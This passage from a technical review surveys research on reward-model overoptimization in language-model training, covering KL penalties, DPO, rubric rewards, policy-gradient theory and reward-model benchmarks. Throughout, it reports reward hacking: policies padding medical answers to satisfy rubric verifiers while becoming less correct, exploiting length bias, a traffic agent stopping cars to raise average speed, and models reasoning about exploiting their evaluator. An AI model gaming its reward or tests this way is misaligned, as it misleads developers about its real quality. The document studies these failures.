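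Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the gain. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had no more effect on the gold score than stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

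As with judges, shared errors go undetected. Five reward models that all learned to overrate long answers will agree about a long, bad one.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, train the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting policy. The policy then has no proxy reward model to exploit, so one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

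Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment methods also overoptimize. They trained language models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL control. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. With weak KL control, the best result often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

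The smallest model started to get worse almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with a method called IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a bias toward long summaries.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

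Training can go wrong even without a reward model to exploit. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of answers A and B, with each preferred once, and nothing about answer C. The training loss is lowest when A and B are equally favored relative to the start. A policy that produces each half the time satisfies this, but so does one that always produces C. The comparisons constrain the relative probabilities of A and B, but not how much probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. In a toy experiment, all three methods moved substantial probability to such answers.

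Direct alignment methods can also be tested against preference labels, because the trained policy implies a reward for each answer based on how much more likely the answer is than it was at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues measured how accurately this implied reward ranked preference pairs. For DPO and a method called SLiC, the accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures; among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. Gao and colleagues had suspected otherwise for separate reward models, where a lower loss seemed to go with a better score after optimization.

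### Training against rubrics

By 2026, many developers were using rubrics as rewards for tasks without checkable answers. A language model, the *verifier*, checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. This can go wrong if the verifier accepts an answer that does not meet a criterion, or if the rubric omits something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On the starting model's answers to the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models about 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B about 92%. At intervals during training, they counted how many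 of the criteria that the verifier marked as newly satisfied were ones that all three panel models rejected.

With the weak verifier, this share of false gains rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The verifier that agreed more with labels was also the better proxy here, but label agreement could not have shown that training with the weak verifier would start to lower the HealthBench score after step 200.

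The strong verifier did not solve the second problem. Given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this result. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right, so a policy could earn most of the reward by adding material. After training, answers were longer and included more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did only one training run per setting.

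*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up the criteria causes the problem. With a summed score, a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting several easy points. After training on medical rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, including one that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

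The researchers varied how they turned the criteria into a reward. In the table, "Coverage" is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and "Appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria held out of training. The same language model assigned both scores.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
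| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the criteria, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Optimizing the usual sum of criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The recovered fraction for appropriateness is therefore negative, regardless of how much improvement was possible. Shorter answers hardly helped, but grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. No reward in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, so combining criteria better is only a partial remedy.

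These results do not follow the usual rise and fall. In a separate set of runs with the sum as the reward, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, and stopping at a later peak would not have helped. The damage also depended on the domain. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but they almost always preferred the trained model in creative and other writing. In science, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other strongly preferred the untrained one.

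A simple check before training could have revealed the medical problem. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This check shows which behavior raises the reward and takes much less compute than a training run, but it does not measure the recovered fraction.

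In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to finding a real reversal. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, as the gold judge. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, the gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. A gold judge that was too strict by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, but one that became stricter as the policy's style changed could.

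They then removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that a policy could not rely on the same shortcut every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science, the gold score peaked at similar levels, 67.5 with the standard reward and 69.8 with 50% of the criteria removed. Over steps 400 to 600, it averaged 50.4 with the standard reward and 57.4 with the 50% version.

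With a 4-billion-parameter model on science, the order did change. The standard reward peaked slightly higher than the 30% version, at 63.2 against 62.6, but averaged more than 5 points lower late in training. The lead at the peak is too small to establish a reversal, and the two peaks may have come at different steps. Still, a developer who compared only the best checkpoints would have seen almost no difference between the rewards, even though the difference was large after 600 steps of training.

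## How the starting policy and the training algorithm change a proxy's value

Shang and colleagues used the same 13 reward models to train four small language models with reinforcement learning, and treated scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true scores. One of the 13, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, agreed with ArmoRM on the ranking of 82.8% of labeled pairs, the sixth-highest rate. The next table shows the results of training with it. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a GPT judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

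| Starting model | True gain with InternLM2-1.8B | True gains with the other 12 | Win rate with InternLM2-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 | 0.9% |

InternLM2-1.8B was the best of the 13 proxies for OLMo, but optimizing it severely degraded the smaller Llama model. Its accuracy on the labeled pairs was the same in every row, so accuracy could not have predicted both results. The experiment does not show why the smaller Llama model got worse, and the severity varied. With a different set of prompts, three runs on that model averaged −0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

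### Probability times advantage

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses *policy gradient*, which changes the model in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, a *logit* $\theta_y$, for each output $y$, and the output's probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Raising one logit slightly makes that output more likely and takes probability from all the others in proportion to their size. If $V$ is the current average reward, the effect on the average is $\pi(y)$ times the difference between the output's reward and $V$. Policy gradient therefore moves each logit at the rate

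$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\left[r(y) - V\right]$$

The bracket is the output's *advantage*. An output that the policy rarely produces hardly moves at first, however high its reward.

Policy gradient therefore responds differently from best-of-n to the same error. In the earlier three-output example, the proxy overrated an exploit that the starting policy produced 0.1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 selected it 63% of the time. Under policy gradient, the good output's logit at first rises 166 times as fast as the exploit's. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the good output reaches a probability of 95% at about time 12, and the exploit does not take over until about time 40,000. Stopping training between those times gives nearly all of the possible improvement.

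A proxy can also do worse under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared reward models using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the starting policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Three kinds of reward model gave similar gold scores under best-of-n, but with PPO, a common policy gradient method, the results from two of them quickly got worse. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards answers that the starting policy would almost never give.

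### Reward variance

The rule for the logits also limits how fast the average reward can rise. With one logit per output, the rate is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,[r(y)-V]^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,[r(y)-V]^2$$

The right-hand side is the *reward variance*, the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers. If a proxy gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, its reward variance is low and the policy gradient is very small, even if the proxy ranks those answers perfectly.

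*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends this to language models that write one token at a time. If the reward variance under the starting policy is $v$, raising the average of any reward, proxy or true, by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out that training starts slowly and then suddenly accelerates.

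Two further theorems in the paper assume that each output has its own logit and that gradients are exact, neither of which holds in real training. One shows that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly when trained with a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly. It can improve quickly with a reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly, because that model scores one good output far above everything else.

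The other theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. Suppose reward model A gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to all others, and reward model B does this for a different excellent answer. A policy that sometimes produces A's high-scoring answer but almost never B's will improve quickly when trained with A and hardly at all when trained with B. B is better for a policy that sometimes produces B's high-scoring answer but almost never A's.

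### An accurate proxy that teaches slowly

The researchers tested these ideas on the language model Pythia-2.8B, again with ArmoRM as the true objective. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, ranging from only comparisons between Pythia's own answers to only comparisons between answers in an existing dataset. They also built a sixth proxy by multiplying the true rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This proxy still ranked every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly, but gave almost no signal on the scaled-down half.

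When all the rewards were put on a common overall scale, the reward variance was 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained reward models, 0.26 for the true reward and 0.11 for the sixth proxy. The true reward improved much more slowly under the sixth proxy than under less accurate ones. Early in training, optimizing one of the imperfect proxies raised the true reward more than optimizing the true reward directly, so that proxy's recovered fraction was above 1. With longer training, the gains from imperfect proxies leveled off sooner than those from the true reward and could turn into losses.

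The next table shows how well each property of the six proxies predicted the true gain after one epoch.

| Property of the proxy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of both accuracies | −0.397 | 0.200 |
| Reward variance averaged with accuracy | 0.940 | 0.828 |

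The experiment compared only six proxies, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate but slow, which accounts for much of accuracy's poor performance. Four variations of the experiment changed the starting model, its earlier training, the true objective or the scaling of the rewards. In these, the Pearson correlation for reward variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. Averaging reward variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.29 in one variation and 0.73 to 0.89 in the other three. The evidence supports using reward variance alongside accuracy, but not in place of it.

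The handicap also depends on the training method. The main experiment used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the pattern in preliminary tests, probably because doing so also amplifies the noise in the gradient. But the standard version of GRPO, a related method, divides each prompt's scores by their own spread, which should undo most of the damage to the sixth proxy.

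With more accurate proxies, the policy typically reached a given true gain at a lower KL divergence. Accuracy therefore matters more to a developer who limits how far the policy can move than to one who limits training time.

### Whether the best public reward model changes

The researchers also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest true gain, 0.320, for Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on the UltraFeedback dataset. For Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the smallest gain, 0.097, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest, 0.124.

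Some of these differences are unreliable. When the researchers used GRPO for the fine-tuned version, RM-Tulu-V2-8B went from first to last, but the four gains were all between 0.274 and 0.290, within the noise. The best reward model can change with the starting policy, but does not always. Among starting models with about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain in all three cases.

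### Errors that do not matter

Shang and colleagues use the logit rule to classify a proxy's errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. Their proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a linear model of the logits. Their strongest results are for outputs that share no features.

An error is usually benign if the proxy scores the output below the starting policy's average. The output's advantage is then negative, and it stays negative because the average proxy reward only rises during training. Scoring a terrible answer −0.5 instead of −1 only changes how quickly the policy stops producing it. The exception is when the output is the best one, because the low score prevents the policy from learning it.

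A proxy's errors on improbable outputs are also harmless for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that if a proxy errs only on sufficiently rare outputs, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, up to a chosen time. The maximum probability that these outputs can have under this guarantee shrinks exponentially as the chosen time increases. In the three-output example, the exploit was harmless at time 12 but disastrous after time 40,000.

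### Why scoring a mediocre output low can help

In the earlier example of training that stalls on a mediocre output, the true rewards are 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each of the others. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations of this case, the starting policy produces the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and three bad ones 15% each. The average reward is 0, so each output's advantage equals its reward.

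The best output's logit then rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre output's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre output has the smaller advantage but is ten times as likely, so its logit rises eight times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely from the first step, even though its logit is rising. Its probability eventually falls to about 0.02%.

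Now suppose a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average proxy reward is −0.9, and only the best output has a positive advantage, 1.9. Its logit rises at 0.095 while all the other logits fall. The next table shows the average *true* reward over time in both runs, in the limit of small steps. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues used, one unit of time is ten steps.

| Time | Training on the true reward | Training on the proxy | Recovered fraction |
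|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.25 |

The proxy is worse at first because it takes probability away from a fairly good output. Training on the proxy reaches a true reward of 0.9 at about time 17, while training on the true reward doesn't reach it until after time 30,000. Training on the true reward is slow because once nearly every output is that fairly good one, there is little variation left to learn from.

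Choosing the reward with the higher variance under the starting policy would have been a mistake here. That variance is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the proxy, but the true reward's variance falls to about 0.01 by time 100 of training. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough, under conditions somewhat stricter than those in this example.

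The same mechanism makes a subtler error harmful. If the proxy gives a common bad output a mediocre score rather than a low one, training can stall at that output, even though the proxy correctly ranks the best output first.

Giving a mediocre output a low score can stop being beneficial when that output is similar to the best one. If the two share features, making one more likely also raises the other's logit, so learning the mediocre output can help the policy reach the best one. When they are extremely similar, the policy may reach the best output only if the mediocre one receives a mediocre score.

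### Partial credit

This analysis bears on whether to reward partly correct answers, a common design choice. Shang and colleagues added two constraints to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In one dataset, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if both were met.

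When the starting model was much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In this setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught the model both constraints in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither, probably because it produced too few fully correct answers to learn from. When the two constraints were about equally likely to be met at the start, both rewards tended to work.

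The starting probabilities alone do not determine whether partial credit works. With other pairs of constraints, the model learned both quickly from partial credit, even though one was much easier at first. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which the starting policy almost never gave a fully correct answer, and the best approach was to begin with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing credit later. A developer can easily estimate the starting probabilities by sampling, and should be wary of partial credit if fully correct answers are uncommon but not vanishingly rare.

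### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts benign errors as heavily as harmful ones. Shang and colleagues therefore propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if the rejected answer's proxy score is below the average for the starting policy's own answers to that prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected answer 3, but the policy's answers average 4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will tend to make both answers less likely. Measuring harm-aware accuracy requires sampling from the starting policy, so the result for the same reward model can differ between policies.

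They tested it on the four starting models and 13 reward models from the opening example, with three training runs for each combination. For each kind of accuracy, the next table shows the true gain from the most accurate reward model alongside the best gain available.

| Starting model | Highest ordinary accuracy | Highest harm-aware accuracy | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
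| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.187 | 2.187 | 2.257 |

Selecting by harm-aware accuracy yielded the best reward model for both Llama models, reducing selection regret from 26 and 18 to zero. For OLMo, it yielded a worse reward model than selecting by ordinary accuracy.

It ranked all 13 better, but still poorly. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it raised the rank correlation with the true gain from about −0.1 to just under 0.4, but for OLMo the correlation stayed at about −0.2. No version of accuracy they tried reached a correlation of 0.4 for any of the four models. Giving more weight to pairs of likely answers did not consistently help, so accuracy's poor performance was probably not mainly due to errors on unlikely answers.

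These low correlations depend heavily on which reward model serves as the simulated truth. Shang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the judge in place of ArmoRM. The rank correlation was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 reward models in that test came from the same family as the new judge, which may have made the agreement look stronger than it would with human judges. Harm-aware accuracy had the higher correlation under both judges, but it remains unclear how far either measure can be trusted.

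### Gains from a reward with no information

In an extreme case, a starting policy can improve without any useful signal from the proxy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Training on correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The random rewards therefore had a recovered fraction of 0.74.

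Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that the usual chat format sharply lowers Qwen's starting accuracy. Much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format and recovering the accuracy it already had without the format.

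Another explanation is that clipping large updates, a common safeguard in the algorithm, reinforces the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. A third is the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the model's role directly by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version, whose earlier training included only 5 billion more tokens of text, gained more on average. Since the answers and rewards were the same, something about the model itself must have made the difference.

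A developer can check for this problem by training a copy of the model on random scores. If the copy makes most of the gain that the model made when trained on the proxy, the developer cannot use the benchmark to tell a good proxy from a useless one for that starting policy.

### More capable agents

Older work on simulated agents had already shown that a proxy's value depends on the learner. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's neural network and, in some cases, the agent's training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations. For five of the proxies, more capable agents got a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the drop was abrupt.

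In one traffic simulation, the true objective was to reduce commuting time, and the proxy was the cars' average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the merging cars. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it also raised commuting time, because the merging cars stayed stopped. Someone who tested the proxy only with smaller networks would have missed this problem and approved the proxy.

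Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. Only the traffic case above had a negative correlation. In some others, the true reward fell even though the two rewards remained positively correlated. Correlation was still informative, because the negatively correlated pair had the worst failure and the most highly correlated pairs had none. Greater capability sometimes helped. In one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks generally flew better and earned more true points.

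These agents were small, and the researchers wrote the true objectives themselves, so the thresholds are weak evidence of where a language model would fail. Recent results with language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in one environment, where reward hacking appeared only in models large enough to show measurable signs of reasoning about the evaluator and how to exploit it. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, both weak and strong models did well on the tests they could see. The stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though never zero. A more capable model may be better both at finding a proxy's errors and at working out what the developer wanted.

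## Whether reward model benchmarks predict trained models

Training a policy with every candidate reward model is expensive, so most developers first compare the reward models on a benchmark of labeled answers and train with only the most accurate ones. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Several groups have trained policies to test how well benchmark scores predict the performance of the trained policies.

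### Accuracy and the results of optimization

For their label-noise experiment, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They measured accuracy on RewardBench's answers and the recovered fraction on its 2,733 distinct prompts.

The rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO come from 90 pairs of a proxy and a simulated truth. Wen and colleagues also scored where the most accurate of the nine proxies finished, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a proxy picked at random, so accuracy was useful for choosing a proxy.

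It's less clear that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. In a later experiment with the same ten reward models, the correlation for PPO without a KL penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the earlier one, probably because training runs vary. That difference is nearly as large as the one between PPO and best-of-n. A moderate KL penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, which fits the idea that gentler optimization is easier to predict, but the variation between runs makes it hard to be sure.

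Proxies can also differ in ways other than flipped labels. Wen and colleagues trained a second set of reward models on different amounts of data, from 10% to 100%, and a third set from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for the second set than for the third, possibly because the models in the second set were so similar.

In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Frick and colleagues had each of nine reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained the language model to prefer the top-scoring answer to another of the 16. Four of the reward models produced no improvement in the language model.

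A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained model's final Arena score, the highest of the 12 metrics compared across 12 domains. Metrics of how accurately a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with that score. Training requires a reward model to tell apart two answers from the same language model, and it can fail to do this even if it has learned which language models usually write better answers. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was a weaker guide than accuracy on votes. InternLM2-7B had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on those questions but produced the third-best trained model.

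Scoring each reward model mainly on its weakest categories raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. The reasoning is plausible, since training can exploit a weakness in any one area, but nine reward models are too few to establish a difference that small. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the trained models' performance. However, Frick and colleagues picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which weakens this as evidence against the benchmark.

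### One benchmark, two optimizers

The largest test comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. On most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned only on example answers. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen answers' average performance on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. They also tried stronger language models, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice to matter much. The correlation was therefore measured on a model with plenty of room to improve.

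They then trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The next table shows six of them. The best-of-16 and PPO columns show averages over different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

| Reward model's base | Comparisons used to train it | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
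| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row scored highest of the 17 on the benchmark and under best-of-16, but training with it gained only 0.4 points. The one in the fifth row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, but training with it gained 6.1 points.

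Malik and colleagues attribute most of this to *lineage*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model but had different later training. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct produced policies that scored between 54.5 and 56.4. Two reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork's comparisons, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Nine that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts produced scores between 59.5 and 60.7. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap for the mismatched reward models.

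Over all 17 runs, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the PPO result. This comes almost entirely from three reward models that the researchers deliberately degraded with flipped labels. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation is −0.26, which is probably noise, since their PPO results span only 1.2 points and two with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs differ by 0.8 points.

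The results may also have leveled off partly because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs across various settings, which hides any later decline.

A difference in lineage between the reward model and the starting policy is a useful warning, but the evidence for it covers only one starting policy and three reward models from one other lineage. The Chatbot Arena experiment does not fit the pattern, because Skywork, which shares the starting policy's lineage, produced no gain, while InternLM2-7B, which does not share it, did. That experiment used DPO, so lineage may matter more when the policy generates new answers throughout training.

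*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a policy with a better score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts. The researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and the ArenaHard score was the highest.

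### Choosing the test comparisons

Some of these failures might come from testing reward models on the wrong comparisons. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by true score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted the recovered fraction when the preferred answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle.

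They attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which moves the policy towards answers where only agreement at the top matters. The PPO result fits the theory of ranking reversals, but the best-of-n result is puzzling. Best-of-1,280 almost always returns an answer from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking, so agreement at the top should matter there too. One possible reason is that randomly flipping labels makes a reward model worse throughout the ranking, so its accuracy in the middle would also indicate how good it is at the top.

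Taking the test answers from the policy that will be optimized did not reliably raise the correlation. With answers from that policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's own mixture. Labeling five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When Wen and colleagues held the annotation budget fixed, the extra answers were still worthwhile for best-of-n but not for PPO.

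The subject of the prompts made a bigger difference. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with the recovered fraction, while accuracy on code correlated at only 0.24. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another when a single policy trains on all of them.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) supports matching the benchmark to the task. It introduces a benchmark covering ten cultures and uses 17 varied reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the starting policy that Malik and colleagues used. Scores on the new benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results on cultural tests, while scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%. The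 reward models had different base models, so a benchmark can be informative despite a mismatch in lineage.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried the same for individual tastes. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of good answers, where one answer follows a particular user's criteria and the other violates them. They used six reward models to optimize the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger language model judged the results against the same users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalized benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

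Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. A random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. They also emphasize NDCG, which gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking and was above 0.91 for both methods. But with six reward models, ranking the best one first guarantees an NDCG of at least about 0.90, however badly the other five are ordered, and random orderings average about 0.70. The benchmark did rank the best one first, which is what a developer wants, but a random ordering would do so one time in six.

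InternLM2-1.8B had by far the lowest accuracy, about 54%, but ranked second under both methods. PPO training with it raised the policy's score from 0.136 to 0.329, close to the 0.333 achieved with the top-ranked model. InternLM2-20B, with an accuracy of 66%, instead lowered the score to 0.077. InternLM2-1.8B also gave very uneven results in experiments by Shang and colleagues, who list its RewardBench 2 score as only 39.0.

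### Whether the judge is right for the right reasons

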